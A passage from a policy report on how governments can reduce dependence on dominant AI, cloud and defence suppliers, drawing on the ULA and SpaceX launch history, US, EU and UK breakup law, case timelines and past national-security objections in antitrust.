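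Reducing dependence is easier to start than a breakup, because officials can begin with the next contract without going to court. But they have to keep paying for alternatives even in years when the leading supplier is better and cheaper.

### Tools for making a supplier replaceable

Multi-sourcing means buying the same function from several suppliers so that the buyer can drop any one of them. Kovacic (2007), writing as an FTC commissioner in *Statement of Commissioner William E. Kovacic*, said that competition agencies and the Pentagon should generally presume in favour of at least two suppliers for every weapon system or subsystem. He added that this presumption can fail when engineers, production workers and launch crews learn by doing. If a government splits a small number of rocket launches between two companies, neither may get enough practice. *Competition, Procurement and Learning-By-Doing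 in the Space Launch Industry*, a working paper, models an industry in which past launches make a rocket cheaper and more reliable, and the government can take that into account when it chooses a supplier.

Lack of practice is a smaller problem for AI models, because OpenAI and Google learn from their commercial customers even when the Pentagon buys from someone else. It may be a larger problem for work on classified networks, where companies can gain experience only through government contracts.

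A second supplier is of little use if the work cannot move to it. A ministry can require a common interface through which applications send requests to any supplier's model, and keep its own copies of prompts, data and test results. It can also occasionally run a second model on the same tasks to find out what would change if it switched.

Mobile telephony is the usual precedent for open interfaces. Network operators and equipment makers write common specifications through a standards body, 3GPP, so equipment from different companies works together. OECD's *National security considerations in competition enforcement* credits such standards with supporting competition, but warns that this cooperation can also close off other technical approaches, particularly when some companies cannot take part. A common interface would also help less with AI than with telephones, because two models can accept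 the same request and answer it differently. Engineers would still have to test the replacement.

Firewalls and non-discrimination duties deal with a supplier that competes against its own customers. A firewall stops one part of a company from seeing confidential information that another part receives from rivals, and a non-discrimination duty requires the company to sell to those rivals on equal terms. The FTC imposed both on Northrop Grumman in 2018, after it bought Orbital ATK, the main American maker of solid rocket motors, which Northrop's competitors needed. The firewall separated the motor business from the rest of Northrop. The Pentagon could appoint a compliance officer to check that Northrop complied, according to Kovacic in *Competition Policy Retrospective*.

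South Korea's competition authority imposed similar duties in 2023, when the Hanwha group bought the shipbuilder DSME. The companies had argued that the defence procurement agency, as the only buyer, already oversaw prices and specifications, but the authority still saw a risk that Hanwha would shut out rivals.

In AI, the obvious candidate for a firewall is a cloud company that rents computers to rival model makers. It could learn how much capacity a rival was using and guess when a new model was coming, and a firewall would keep that information from its own model team. A defence ministry can check compliance better than most regulators because it uses the product every day and can send its own inspector.

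### Utility-style regulation and public ownership

Utility-style regulation applies such duties to a whole business. A regulator typically requires the company to serve every customer on published terms, approves its prices, and can stop it from withdrawing a service abruptly. Narechania and Sitaraman draw on this tradition in proposing that computing power be sold like electricity, although they would combine this with separation.

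The duty to serve appeals to a dependent state because a supplier could no longer withdraw. But it might also have forced Anthropic to supply Claude for the surveillance and weapons uses it had refused. Whether that is a benefit depends on how much one trusts the government that is buying.

Public ownership goes further. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *National Security Case for AI* (2024) argues for public AI on security grounds and disputes the view that the United States must depend on its leading companies to stay ahead of China. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government own half of the large AI companies. Senior Trump administration officials reportedly held preliminary talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about acquiring shares or sharing profits.

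Adam Thierer objects to all of this in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes or profit-sharing "soft", and thinks both rest on the assumption that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. He argues that people find out which ideas work when many firms can try them in a market. Once officials co-own the firms, they have to decide which companies to support and which technical solutions go ahead. He prefers broad-based taxes or regulations that apply generally.

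His objection is strong against equity stakes, and the state's dependence is another reason against them. A government that owned half of OpenAI would lose money whenever it moved work to Google, so it would have less incentive to keep an alternative ready. The objection is weaker against government-owned data centres of the kind the Pentagon wants for training models on classified data, which would add a source of computing power and leave the model makers as they are.

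### The United Launch Alliance

The rocket launch market offers the best test of whether purchasing can make up for a lost competitor. In May 2005 Boeing and Lockheed Martin announced plans to combine their launch businesses in a joint venture, the United Launch Alliance (ULA). They were the only two suppliers of medium-to-heavy launches to the American government, so the FTC regarded the deal as a merger to monopoly.

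The Pentagon accepted that the venture would probably raise prices and harm innovation. It was unimpressed by the companies' promise to save about $150 million a year, but it thought there were too few launches to keep two teams proficient and that a single team would have fewer failures. Kovacic recalls that the FTC saw little chance of persuading a judge to prefer its view of national security to the Pentagon's. Even if the FTC had won, the Pentagon could have held a contest and bought only from the winner, although a presidential directive to keep two families of rockets partly restricted that option. In October 2006 the commissioners voted 5–0 to let the venture go ahead.

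The FTC did not try to restore competition between the two rocket makers. Its order set three conditions on related business:

- ULA had to cooperate on equivalent terms with every maker of government spacecraft, including those that competed with its parents.
- Boeing's and Lockheed's spacecraft businesses had to give equal consideration to every launch company when they bid to deliver a satellite in orbit.
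- All three companies had to protect confidential information they received from rivals.

These conditions lapsed in 2017 and did not cover the supply of engines. PYMNTS reports a later allegation that ULA used an exclusive contract to stop an engine supplier from selling to other rocket companies, including Orbital Sciences.

New competitors were supposed to undo the rest of the harm from the merger, though the FTC's published analysis called this unlikely. In private, Pentagon and NASA officials assured the commissioners that they would do their best to help newcomers qualify, above all SpaceX, which had yet to launch a rocket successfully. Elon Musk met each commissioner and sought conditions that would let SpaceX win government contracts, rather than asking them to block the merger. The FTC never wrote the officials' assurances into its order.

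NASA set up a programme for private companies to carry cargo into orbit, gave SpaceX a $1.6 billion contract in 2008 to supply the International Space Station, and in 2014 chose SpaceX alongside Boeing to carry astronauts. The Air Force was slower. SpaceX sued in 2014 over launches the Air Force had awarded to ULA without competition, and Progressive Policy Institute's *Reigniting Rocket Competition* (2025) counts the suit as a success. The Air Force then opened more launches to bidding. SpaceX won its first Air Force contract with a bid of $83 million, about 40 per cent below what ULA had been charging, and ULA cut the price of its Atlas V rocket by about a third.

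The International Center for Law & Economics' *In Space, No One Can See Your HHI* suggests that the merger that formed ULA may have been good for taxpayers and perhaps even for competition. ULA completed 140 launches without a failure by July 2020, but the Boeing and Lockheed teams stayed largely separate inside it for years, with duplicate management, so it is hard to credit the record to the merger. The price cuts came from SpaceX's entry, which the merger order neither required nor paid for.

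Kovacic, who voted for the ULA deal and says he is not a neutral observer, thinks the decision turned out well. He also offers a less flattering reading, that the FTC gave in because it had no choice. Musk had put SpaceX's chance of reaching orbit at about one in ten. The ULA case shows that public purchasing can create a competitor to a monopolist, but one success at those odds is little evidence of how often it would. It also took about ten years, during which the Pentagon had no alternative to ULA for these launches. Keeping Boeing and Lockheed apart would have preserved two suppliers from the start, though perhaps less practised ones.

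### From ULA to SpaceX

SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 national-security launches in 2025, according to Defense One's *Blue Origin rocket explosion shows 'fragility' of national-security launch plans* (2026). Todd Harrison, a defence space expert at the American Enterprise Institute, calls SpaceX's near monopoly a vulnerability.

Having two launch suppliers helped the Space Force when one ran into trouble. On 12 February 2026 a booster on ULA's new Vulcan rocket malfunctioned, and by 20 March the Space Force had moved a GPS satellite from Vulcan to SpaceX's Falcon 9 (SatNews, *Space Force Reassigns Final GPS III Mission to SpaceX Following Vulcan Anomaly*, 2026). In October it reassigned six launches to SpaceX (SatNews, *Space Force Reassigns Six National Security Launches to SpaceX Amid Vulcan Grounding*, 2026).

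Moving work to SpaceX made the Space Force more dependent on it while its other options were shrinking. Blue Origin, which hopes to become the third supplier, lost a New Glenn rocket in a May explosion that also damaged its only launch pad. In November a Vulcan rocket failed about ten minutes into a mission for Amazon. Novelly (2026) writes in *ULA's Vulcan mishap underscores U.S. "launch crisis"* that SpaceX plans to scale down Falcon 9 in favour of its much larger Starship. Politico reported that the Space Force had recently tried to book three future missions, that SpaceX declined them, and that no other company offered to take them. Boggioni (2026) relays that report in *Pentagon blindsided as Musk's SpaceX disrupts military satellite program* and adds that many military satellites do not suit Starship.

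Purchasing replaced dependence on ULA with dependence on SpaceX, which is harder to manage in one respect. The Pentagon has less commercial leverage over SpaceX than it had over ULA, which existed largely to launch for the government. In 2025, SpaceX's launch business lost about $657 million, while Starlink, its satellite internet service, earned $4.4 billion.

Defenders of multi-sourcing reply that the government should do more of it. The Space Force says it uses a variety of providers so that no change of rocket endangers national security, and in July it let two start-ups, Impulse Space and Relativity Federal, compete for its launches (Novelly, 2026, *Space Force adds two startups to military's growing list*). But letting more companies compete does not by itself add launch capacity. The research firm Quilty Space found that established rocket makers typically missed their first launch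 dates by two to four years, and that new providers average fewer than three launches a year in their first five years. Harrison wants the government to pay for spare capacity, because profit-maximising companies will not build enough of it on their own.

Separation might have helped with part of the problem. SpaceX seems to have designed Starship around its own Starlink satellites, and an independent launch company would have had more reason to keep flying the rocket that its other customers needed. But that company would have lost Starlink's income, and the Space Force would still have had only one dependable launcher.

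### How independent are several AI suppliers?

Changing models is easier than changing rockets, and the Pentagon moved to several models in 2026 after dropping Claude. But Marciniak warns about models that share a cloud or a chip supplier, so having many vendors can protect a state less than it appears to. Suppose a ministry can use three models, all running on one cloud. In a given year, each model has a 2 per cent chance of becoming unavailable and the cloud has a 1 per cent chance, all independent. With one model, the ministry would have about a 3 per cent chance of losing the service. With three, the chance would be about 1 per cent, and adding more models could not bring it below the cloud's own 1 per cent risk. Running all three on a second, equally reliable cloud as well would cut it to about 0.01 per cent.

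Real failures are less independent than that, since two cloud providers may use the same chips or software, and several companies may object to the same contract terms. Rocket companies also share launch bases. The Space Force relies mainly on two, Cape Canaveral and Vandenberg, and its planning document describes this as a lasting vulnerability to natural hazards and disruption.

Defenders of this approach propose buying from several suppliers at each layer. Corrigan lists more competition among computing providers as one of three policy goals, along with fairer conditions for makers of models and applications and open channels for distributing AI products. A ministry could require every important model to run on two clouds that its security officials have already approved. That would be expensive, and a company that sells both a cloud and a model might refuse to put its model on a rival's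 machines. The ministry would then need a contract term or a law requiring the company to offer its model on other clouds, because a non-discrimination duty only governs how a cloud treats other firms' models.

Finding a second supplier is harder for chips than for cloud services, but relying on a single chip maker is less dangerous in the short run. Processors that a data centre already owns keep working if their maker stops selling, whereas a cloud company can withdraw its service overnight. A ministry with limited money should therefore probably secure a second cloud provider before a second chip maker.

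### Who would write the conditions

A purchasing officer can arrange to buy from several suppliers, but it usually takes a regulator or a court to impose a firewall or a duty to treat rivals equally across a whole company. The Institute for Security and Technology started a project on how to design such remedies for AI laboratories, including what a principled framework would look like and when national security should be the deciding factor. The project covers only remedies imposed after the government has won its case. It does not propose changing the test for breaking antitrust law or exempting firms that matter to national security.

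In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2025), Gabrielle Tran, who works on the project, expected AI companies facing antitrust scrutiny to raise security arguments more often. She said courts have usually treated such arguments as secondary unless they bear on competition, and that in areas such as mergers, other bodies, including the committee that reviews foreign investment, are better equipped to judge them. The institute's website, which now labels the project "Archive", lists the project's questions but offers no finished framework for answering them.

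## What legal routes to a breakup exist, and how long they take

American law offers two main ways to break up a company. The government can sue, in which case it has to prove that the company broke antitrust law and then persuade a judge that a breakup is the right remedy. Or Congress can ban a kind of corporate structure without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. Congress could cite the state's dependence on a firm as the reason for such a law. In court, that dependence would mostly come up as a reason to leave the firm alone, because being a supplier the state cannot drop is not an offence.

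The courts look unpromising at present as a route to a breakup. According to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, the Justice Department and the FTC have failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up a large technology company, two against Google and one against Meta. Trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come.

### Proving a monopoly

Most breakup cases rest on section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which makes it illegal to monopolise a market, though simply having a monopoly is legal. Under the Supreme Court's test in *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the government must show that a company has monopoly power in a defined market and gained or kept it by something other than a better product, business skill or luck. Judges usually infer monopoly power from a large market share that rivals cannot easily erode. In the Alcoa case of 1945, Judge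 Learned Hand thought 90 per cent was enough, 60 or 64 per cent doubtful and a third certainly too little. Later courts have seldom found monopoly power where a company's share was below half.

The share depends on how the judge defines the market, and the FTC's case against Meta failed on this point. The FTC sued in December 2020 over Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. It defined the market as personal social networking, meaning services people use to keep up with friends and family. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025. He held that the FTC had to prove that Meta was a monopolist now, regardless of whether it had been one when it bought the two companies, and he found that it now competed with TikTok and YouTube. Meta makes the same argument on appeal. It says friends' posts make up less than 15 per cent of what people see in Facebook's feed and 5 per cent on Instagram,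 according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). In October the FTC was still pressing the appeals court to reinstate the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

A plaintiff would find it very hard to meet the requirement of a present monopoly against a frontier AI provider while several rivals keep overtaking one another. The best chance would probably be in a narrower market, such as consumer chatbots, where OpenAI has the best-known product. Even there, Google can put Gemini in front of everyone who uses its search engine or an Android phone, and dissatisfied users can switch by simply opening another website.

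The plaintiff could also define the market around the government. Courts sometimes accept a market made up of customers who cannot switch, and for a time the Pentagon's classified work relied on Claude alone. But the department moved most of that work to other models within months, so Anthropic's power was not the lasting kind that section 2 covers. Anthropic also got its position because the Pentagon chose it, and a supplier that simply wins a contract has not broken the law, even if it has no substitute.

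Other layers of the AI stack look more like monopolies. NVIDIA's 80 to 95 per cent share of graphics processors would probably meet the first half of the test, while Amazon's share of cloud computing, roughly 30 per cent, would not. But splitting NVIDIA would do little for a ministry that depends on a model or a data centre.

All this makes it hard to avoid the later half of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is difficult to control because it is already entrenched. A case could succeed only after one firm had been well ahead for years, when its government customers would be hardest to move.

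Merger law has a lower bar. Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids buying a company, or shares in one, if the purchase may substantially lessen competition, and the government can challenge a purchase long after it closes. The chemical company du Pont bought about 23 per cent of General Motors between 1917 and 1919. The Justice Department sued in 1949, the Supreme Court found a violation in 1957, and in 1961 the Court ordered du Pont to give up all the shares. The justices called divestiture "simple, relatively easy to administer, and sure".

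Section 7 could therefore reach Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, or SpaceX's combination with xAI. It would be less useful against Google, which built most of its cloud business itself, although it bought DeepMind in 2014. Enforcers have already hesitated to force the sale of AI holdings. In November 2024 the Justice Department proposed that Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including one in Anthropic. It withdrew the proposal the following March, saying that a ban on such holdings could have unintended consequences in a changing industry.

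### Justifying a sale

If the government wins on liability, it still has to justify structural relief under a standard that comes from the Microsoft case. The Justice Department and a group of states sued in May 1998, accusing Microsoft of using its control of PC operating systems to suppress rival software such as Netscape's browser. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ruled against the company, and in June 2000 he ordered it to split into one firm for Windows and another for everything else. He suspended the order while Microsoft appealed.

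In June 2001 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the main finding, that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, but cancelled the breakup order. Judge Jackson had heard no evidence on the remedy and had barely explained his choice. The appeals court had also rejected some of the violations on which he based it.

The judges then said that before ordering a breakup again, a lower court would need a clearer sign that the company's conduct was a significant cause of its monopoly. To find a company liable, a court need only decide that the conduct was reasonably capable of helping it keep its monopoly. The judges added that courts had mostly broken up companies formed by mergers, and that a company that had grown as a single unit might be much harder to divide. The Justice Department gave up on a breakup that September, and in November 2002 another judge approved behavioural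 remedies.

Suppose Google paid phone makers to install only Gemini. A court could find Google liable because such payments might plausibly keep rivals out. To make Google sell its cloud business, the government would have to show that the payments largely explained Gemini's dominance, and probably that owning the cloud business contributed to it. It would be hard to show that the payments largely explained Gemini's dominance if Gemini had also won users by being good.

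Judge Amit Mehta applied this standard to Google search. He ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly by paying Apple and others to make its search engine the default. The government asked him to make Google sell Chrome, and Google argued, among other things, that a sale would harm national security. Mehta refused to order the sale in September 2025. He found that Google had not used its ownership of Chrome to impose the illegal contracts, and that too little of its dominance could be attributed to those contracts to justify a sale. He also thought generative AI had begun to give Google the competition it had lacked. He banned exclusive distribution deals, including for the Gemini app, and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, but he let it keep paying for placement.

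The government had a stronger case for a sale in advertising technology, the software that sells advertising space on other companies' websites. Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally tied its advertising exchange, AdX, to DFP, the tool publishers use to manage their space. The government wanted Google to sell both. Both were central to the violation and came largely from DoubleClick, which Google bought in 2008, so there was less reason to worry about dividing a company that had grown as a single unit.

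Brinkema nevertheless refused to order a breakup on 2 September 2026. In an opinion unsealed two weeks later, she called divestiture "neither realistic nor needed", as quoted in TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies*, lists her reasons. She thought a breakup would be complex and a great deal of work for Google, and that rules on data sharing and interoperability would achieve the same thing. She also said that the government had not lined up a buyer, that courts do not order divestiture in tying cases, and that AI might upset the advertising market before Google could finish a breakup. She chose behavioural remedies lasting six years, not the fifteen the government had asked for.

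Critics think both judges were too timid. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complains that the judges found Google had broken the law but left it able to do so again. Montoya adds that Google repeatedly replaced one unfair policy with another, and that Brinkema played down this evidence. The Department of Justice (2026) called the result a significant victory. It stressed that Brinkema accepted ending a monopoly as a proper aim of a remedy, and that a remedy may cover products outside the monopolised market.

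That last point could help a government reach an AI business through a search or advertising case, but only with behavioural remedies. Brinkema's reasons for refusing to order a sale would mostly be stronger in a case against an AI firm. The most likely complaint against a company that sells both a cloud and a model is tying, which means making customers take one to get the other. Google's AI business is also at least as integrated as its advertising tools. A judge who is cautious about the advertising market because of AI would be even more cautious about the market for AI itself. The lack of a buyer is easier to overcome, because a company can give shares in the separated business to its own shareholders, as AT&T did in 1984. None of this binds other judges, and higher courts may yet disagree.

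### The same conduct in Europe

The European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over the same advertising business in September 2025 and, unlike the US court, holds that only selling part of Google's services would solve the problem, according to Constantin (2026) in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*.

Article 7 of Regulation 1/2003, the EU's main law on enforcing its competition rules, gives the Commission a general power to order a structural remedy once it has found an infringement. It can do so if no behavioural remedy would be equally effective, or if an equally effective one would burden the company more. Under the preamble, changing a company's structure is proportionate only where that structure creates a substantial risk of lasting or repeated infringement. According to Montoya, Brinkema's view is that a court does not break up a monopolist just to be certain it has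 no incentive to offend again. In EU law, by contrast, an incentive that comes from owning both businesses is a central reason for separating them.

The European Commission has mostly obtained structural changes through settlements. In 2008, for example, the German energy company E.ON agreed to sell its high-voltage electricity grid to end an investigation. An order against an unwilling American company would be a much bigger step, and the EU's courts would review it.

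The Digital Markets Act of 2022 also lets the Commission impose structural remedies on gatekeepers, which are companies whose platforms many businesses need in order to reach customers. The Commission can do this after a further investigation if it finds that a gatekeeper has broken its duties under the Act at least three times in eight years and has kept or extended its position. The first two findings of non-compliance, in April 2025, were against different companies, Apple and Meta, so this power is slow to become available.

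The EU's Digital Markets Act covers cloud computing and virtual assistants, but not AI models as such. In November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses should count as gatekeepers. Even a gatekeeper would have to break the Act's rules repeatedly before it faced a breakup.

Britain's competition authority can order a sale without finding any wrongdoing if it concludes, after a market investigation, that something in the market harms competition. Its predecessor used this power in 2009 to make the airport operator BAA sell Gatwick, Stansted and one of its two main Scottish airports. BAA fought the order in court and completed the last sale in 2013, six years after the investigation began. The authority finished a similar investigation of cloud computing in July 2025. It recommended a closer look at Amazon and Microsoft under Britain's digital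 markets law but did not order either to sell anything.

### Years from complaint to remedy

The judges in the Microsoft appeal were reviewing conduct that had begun more than six years earlier, and they observed that six years "seems like an eternity in the computer industry". Cases have not become much quicker since. The table shows the time from complaint to remedy, and includes Meta's case for comparison. *The Google Ad Tech Remedies Matter to You, Too* (Macpherson, 2026) gives the main dates for advertising technology.

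| Case | Complaint | Remedy | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell System | November 1974 | Settlement approved August 1982; breakup January 1984 | 7.8 to approval, 9.1 to breakup | Broken up by consent |
| Microsoft | May 1998 | Breakup order June 2000; behavioural remedies November 2002 | 2.1 to first order, 4.5 to final one | Left whole |
| Google search | October 2020 | Final judgment December 2025 | 5.1 | Left whole; both sides have appealed |
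| Google advertising technology | January 2023 | Order September 2026 | 3.6 | Left whole; Google has appealed |
| Meta | December 2020 | None; ruling for Meta November 2025 | 4.9 to ruling | FTC has appealed |

The Bell System is the only company in the table that was broken up, and it agreed to the breakup. The order against Microsoft came fastest, partly because Judge Jackson skipped the hearing on remedies. The appeals court overturned the order, in part for that reason. A judge who wanted a breakup order to survive appeal would have to move more slowly.

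Appeals add more time. In the search case, Google asked the appeals court in May 2026 to overturn the whole ruling against it, according to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss* (2026). The government wants the court to go further than Mehta and stop Google from sharing search revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December, as Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports. The court had still set no date when the government filed its next brief on 21 October, six years and a day after the complaint, according to the cover of the Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026).

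Google was already appealing in the advertising case in October, when the appeal came up in a related lawsuit (Law360, *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*). In September, the Justice Department had said only that it was considering its options.

AI companies can rise and fall in the time one of these cases takes. When the government sued over search in October 2020, Anthropic did not exist and ChatGPT was two years away. By the time Mehta gave his final judgment, OpenAI had released GPT-4 and GPT-5. Government buying can change just as fast. Most classified work moved off Claude 14 months after the Pentagon's contract with Anthropic, while Brinkema took 17 months to get from her liability ruling to her remedies order.

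In *Too little, too late*, Bill Baer, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, and Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, conclude that antitrust enforcement after the fact is too slow for technology markets in general. A year earlier, in *Google decision demonstrates need to overhaul competition policy for AI era*, Wheeler and Baer (2025) called for a forward-looking competition policy for AI.

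The dates above support the first half of their argument, at least for models, but it is weaker for the layers of the stack that change slowly. Google still had a monopoly in search when Mehta ruled, nearly four years after the complaint, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google have been the three largest cloud companies for years. A five-year case against one of them would probably end with that company still among the largest.

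Lawsuits can also change a company's behaviour before they end. The Justice Department says that Google's executives repeatedly offered new concessions on the witness stand during the advertising remedies trial. But those concessions were about conduct, and disputes over conduct can continue after the judgment. In October, Google complained that the government's plans for carrying out the search remedy went beyond Mehta's order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

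Anyone who writes rules in advance has to guess how the market will develop. A law built on Narechania and Sitaraman's 2024 forecast that few foundation models would survive might have regulated model makers as monopolists just as they began to compete hard. Nikhil Lai, a Forrester analyst quoted by TechSpot, thinks competition may have to come more from innovation than from litigation. That fairly described the model market in 2026, but it doesn't yet describe the cloud market.

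### Breaking up an industry by statute

Breaking up a firm by statute avoids the need to prove a violation, but it is not always faster. The largest American example is the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935. By the early 1930s a few holding companies, which exist to own shares in other companies, controlled most of the country's private electricity supply. Some owned utilities through several layers of other holding companies, so a small investment at the top could control utilities in many distant states. State regulators could not trace money through the layers, and several groups collapsed after the 1929 crash.

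Section 11 of the Act, which the industry called the "death sentence", required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to limit each holding company to a single integrated utility system, meaning connected plants and lines in one area, plus any businesses that reasonably went with it. A company could keep an additional system only if the system could not stand alone without losing substantial cost savings, lay in the same or adjoining states, and was not too large for local management and effective regulation. The SEC also had to remove unnecessary corporate layers and unfair divisions of voting power.

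The procedure had several steps:

1. Holding companies had to register with the SEC, which opened their structure to inspection.
2. From 1938 the SEC was to examine each group and, after a hearing, order it to sell or dissolve whatever did not comply.
3. A company then had one year to obey, and the SEC could allow a second.
4. A company could instead propose its own plan. The SEC would approve it if it achieved the Act's aims and treated investors fairly, and could ask a federal court to enforce it.

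Most of the large groups refused to register and went to court. The Supreme Court upheld the registration rules in 1938, in a case involving the holding company Electric Bond and Share. The SEC could then turn to separation. In 1942 it ordered the North American Company, which controlled some 80 companies in 17 states and the District of Columbia, to keep only its system around St Louis. North American appealed, but so many justices had to recuse themselves that the Supreme Court could not hear the case for years. The Court upheld the order in April 1946 and the rules on simplification that November.

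It therefore took eleven years to settle that the main provisions were constitutional. Many companies had submitted plans in the meantime, and the number of registered holding companies fell from 216 in 1938 to 18 in 1958. This was slower than any case in the table, but the SEC was reorganising most of an industry. The utilities it was separating already had their own plants and crews.

Two features of the Act would suit the breakup of a firm that the state depends on. Companies drafted many of the plans, subject to official approval, so under a similar law an AI firm and its regulator could schedule the transfer of each classified system around its accreditation. The Supreme Court has already accepted that Congress can regulate the structure of companies that do business across state lines, so the government would not have to win that argument again, though companies would surely challenge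 a new law on other grounds. Congress can still order a sale, as the Supreme Court confirmed in January 2025 when it upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell its American business.

Congress has acted much faster with a simpler rule. In 1934, the government cancelled its airmail contracts over alleged collusion, and army pilots who took over the flights suffered a series of fatal crashes. Congress then passed the Air Mail Act, which barred companies holding the new contracts from owning other aviation businesses. United Aircraft and Transport made Boeing aircraft and Pratt & Whitney engines and ran an airline. Within months it split into three companies, the predecessors of today's Boeing, United Airlines and RTX. Like the Hepburn Act's rule for railroads, the ban was easy to check, and the companies wanted the contracts badly enough to obey.

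No American law yet requires companies to separate their cloud computing and AI model businesses. The closest recent bill, the Ending Platform Monopolies Act of 2021, would have stopped the largest online platforms from owning businesses that gave them a reason to favour their own products. It passed a House committee but went no further. A more modest bill, introduced by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Eric Schmitt in December 2024, dealt with how the Pentagon buys cloud and AI services and would not have changed who owns the suppliers.

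A rule modelled on the Air Mail Act would fall between the two. Congress could bar companies that sell models for classified work from owning the cloud those models run on. This would require no proof of monopoly and no agency to review plans, and it would cover exactly the firms the state depends on. Companies could avoid the rule, though, by giving up the contracts. The airlines of 1934 could hardly afford to do that, because mail revenue covered many of their bills. But a company like Google, with far more commercial customers than military ones, might decide its cloud business was worth more than its Pentagon contracts.

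## Whether security objections stop a breakup

Suppose the Justice Department tried to separate Google's cloud business from its Gemini models. The Pentagon could object that its classified work relied on both, and Google would make the same point. Defence officials might talk the Justice Department out of suing, persuade the president to drop the case, or convince a judge that a sale was too dangerous. Officials have raised such objections in American antitrust cases since at least the Second World War, sometimes on behalf of companies as involved in government work as AI firms are now.

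### Eleven cases in a century

O'Keefe, in *How Will National Security Considerations Affect Antitrust Decisions in AI*, collected American antitrust cases in which security or foreign policy influenced the government. O'Keefe, who worked for OpenAI at the time, searched the secondary literature and some court rulings for cases in which writers had discussed that influence in detail. O'Keefe mentions twelve cases at one point but lists and counts eleven, from the prosecution of German saboteurs in 1916 to a Pentagon proposal on merger review in 2015. The comparison covers five points:

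- directness, meaning whether the conduct that worried security officials was also the conduct that broke antitrust law;
- activeness, meaning whether the government sued or threatened to sue, or instead held back;
- whether the president took part;
- whether security and economic reasoning called for different decisions;
- if they did, which one prevailed.

O'Keefe illustrates an indirect use of antitrust with a company that sells guns and butter. The company wants to merge with another butter maker, and the government delays the merger until the company sells it cheaper guns.

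O'Keefe concludes that security concerns have come up in antitrust enforcement many times over the past century, but that the government has rarely used antitrust to pursue an unrelated security goal. O'Keefe also finds that economic concerns have gained weight over time when the two conflict, and that the president often settles the conflict. The president took part in five of the seven conflicts below.

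| Case | What security or foreign-policy officials wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Union Pacific, 1943 | No prosecution of railroads in wartime | The government dropped the indictment |
| Oil cartel, 1952 | No case that would harm American interests abroad | A criminal case became a civil one and ended in partial settlements |
| United Fruit, 1953 | Delay, and later a quick settlement | The case paused, resumed and ended in a consent decree |
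| Uranium cartel, 1972 | Probably leniency towards allied governments | Gulf Oil paid $40,000; no foreign firm faced charges |
| AT&T, 1974 | Dismissal | AT&T agreed to a breakup |
| Transatlantic air fares, 1984 | An end to the investigation | President Reagan ended it |
| Merger review, 2015 | Power for the Pentagon to block defence mergers | The Pentagon withdrew the proposal |

The claim that economics has gained weight rests on the last three rows, where economic arguments prevailed in two. In one of those two, the 2015 case, the Pentagon wanted tougher merger control, so it doesn't help predict what happens when the Pentagon opposes a breakup. In the other six cases officials mostly wanted leniency, and they largely got it in all but AT&T.

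O'Keefe warns that so few cases support only uncertain conclusions, and that officials may have left no accessible record of their reasons. O'Keefe also searched for cases that security influenced. Such a search tends to miss cases in which officials objected and were ignored, which makes objections look more powerful than they are. It will also miss suits that the government quietly decided not to bring, which has the opposite effect.

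The security argument that delayed the antitrust case against United Fruit soon became a reason to pursue it. The Justice Department had found grounds to sue the company over its hold on the Central American banana trade when Guatemala's left-wing government began seizing its land. Company officials told the State Department that a suit would badly damage the company there, and the Eisenhower administration postponed it. After an American-backed coup overthrew the Guatemalan government in 1954, American officials wanted to show that they did not work for United Fruit, so the case went ahead. O'Keefe calls the resulting consent decree modest, although it required the company to create a competitor from part of its business.

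This is the only case O'Keefe found in which the government pursued a company harder for an unrelated foreign-policy reason, and even this one began on ordinary economic grounds. If the Justice Department had threatened Anthropic with an antitrust suit to make it accept the Pentagon's contract terms, it would have broken with past practice.

### The wartime moratorium

Security officials had the most power over antitrust during the Second World War. Thurman Arnold, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, was pursuing many of the large manufacturers that supplied the military. The companies complained that his investigations were slowing munitions production, and the War and Navy departments passed the complaints to President Roosevelt. According to a veteran lawyer in the division whom O'Keefe quotes, Roosevelt suspended all or most antitrust matters by executive order from 20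 March 1942 until 30 June 1945.

Under this arrangement the Justice Department showed draft indictments to the War and Navy departments, which could stop them. The journalist I. F. Stone counted 21 cases that Arnold lost this way, including five against the du Ponts and two against General Electric. Prosecutors had already obtained indictments in 19 of the 21. The people who stopped the cases were not always impartial, since lawyers, bankers and executives from large companies had taken jobs in the war agencies.

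In 1943 Arnold tried to prosecute the railroads for price-fixing and to indict Averell Harriman, the chairman of Union Pacific, whom Roosevelt appointed ambassador to Moscow that year. The government dropped the indictment, citing national defence, and Arnold resigned.

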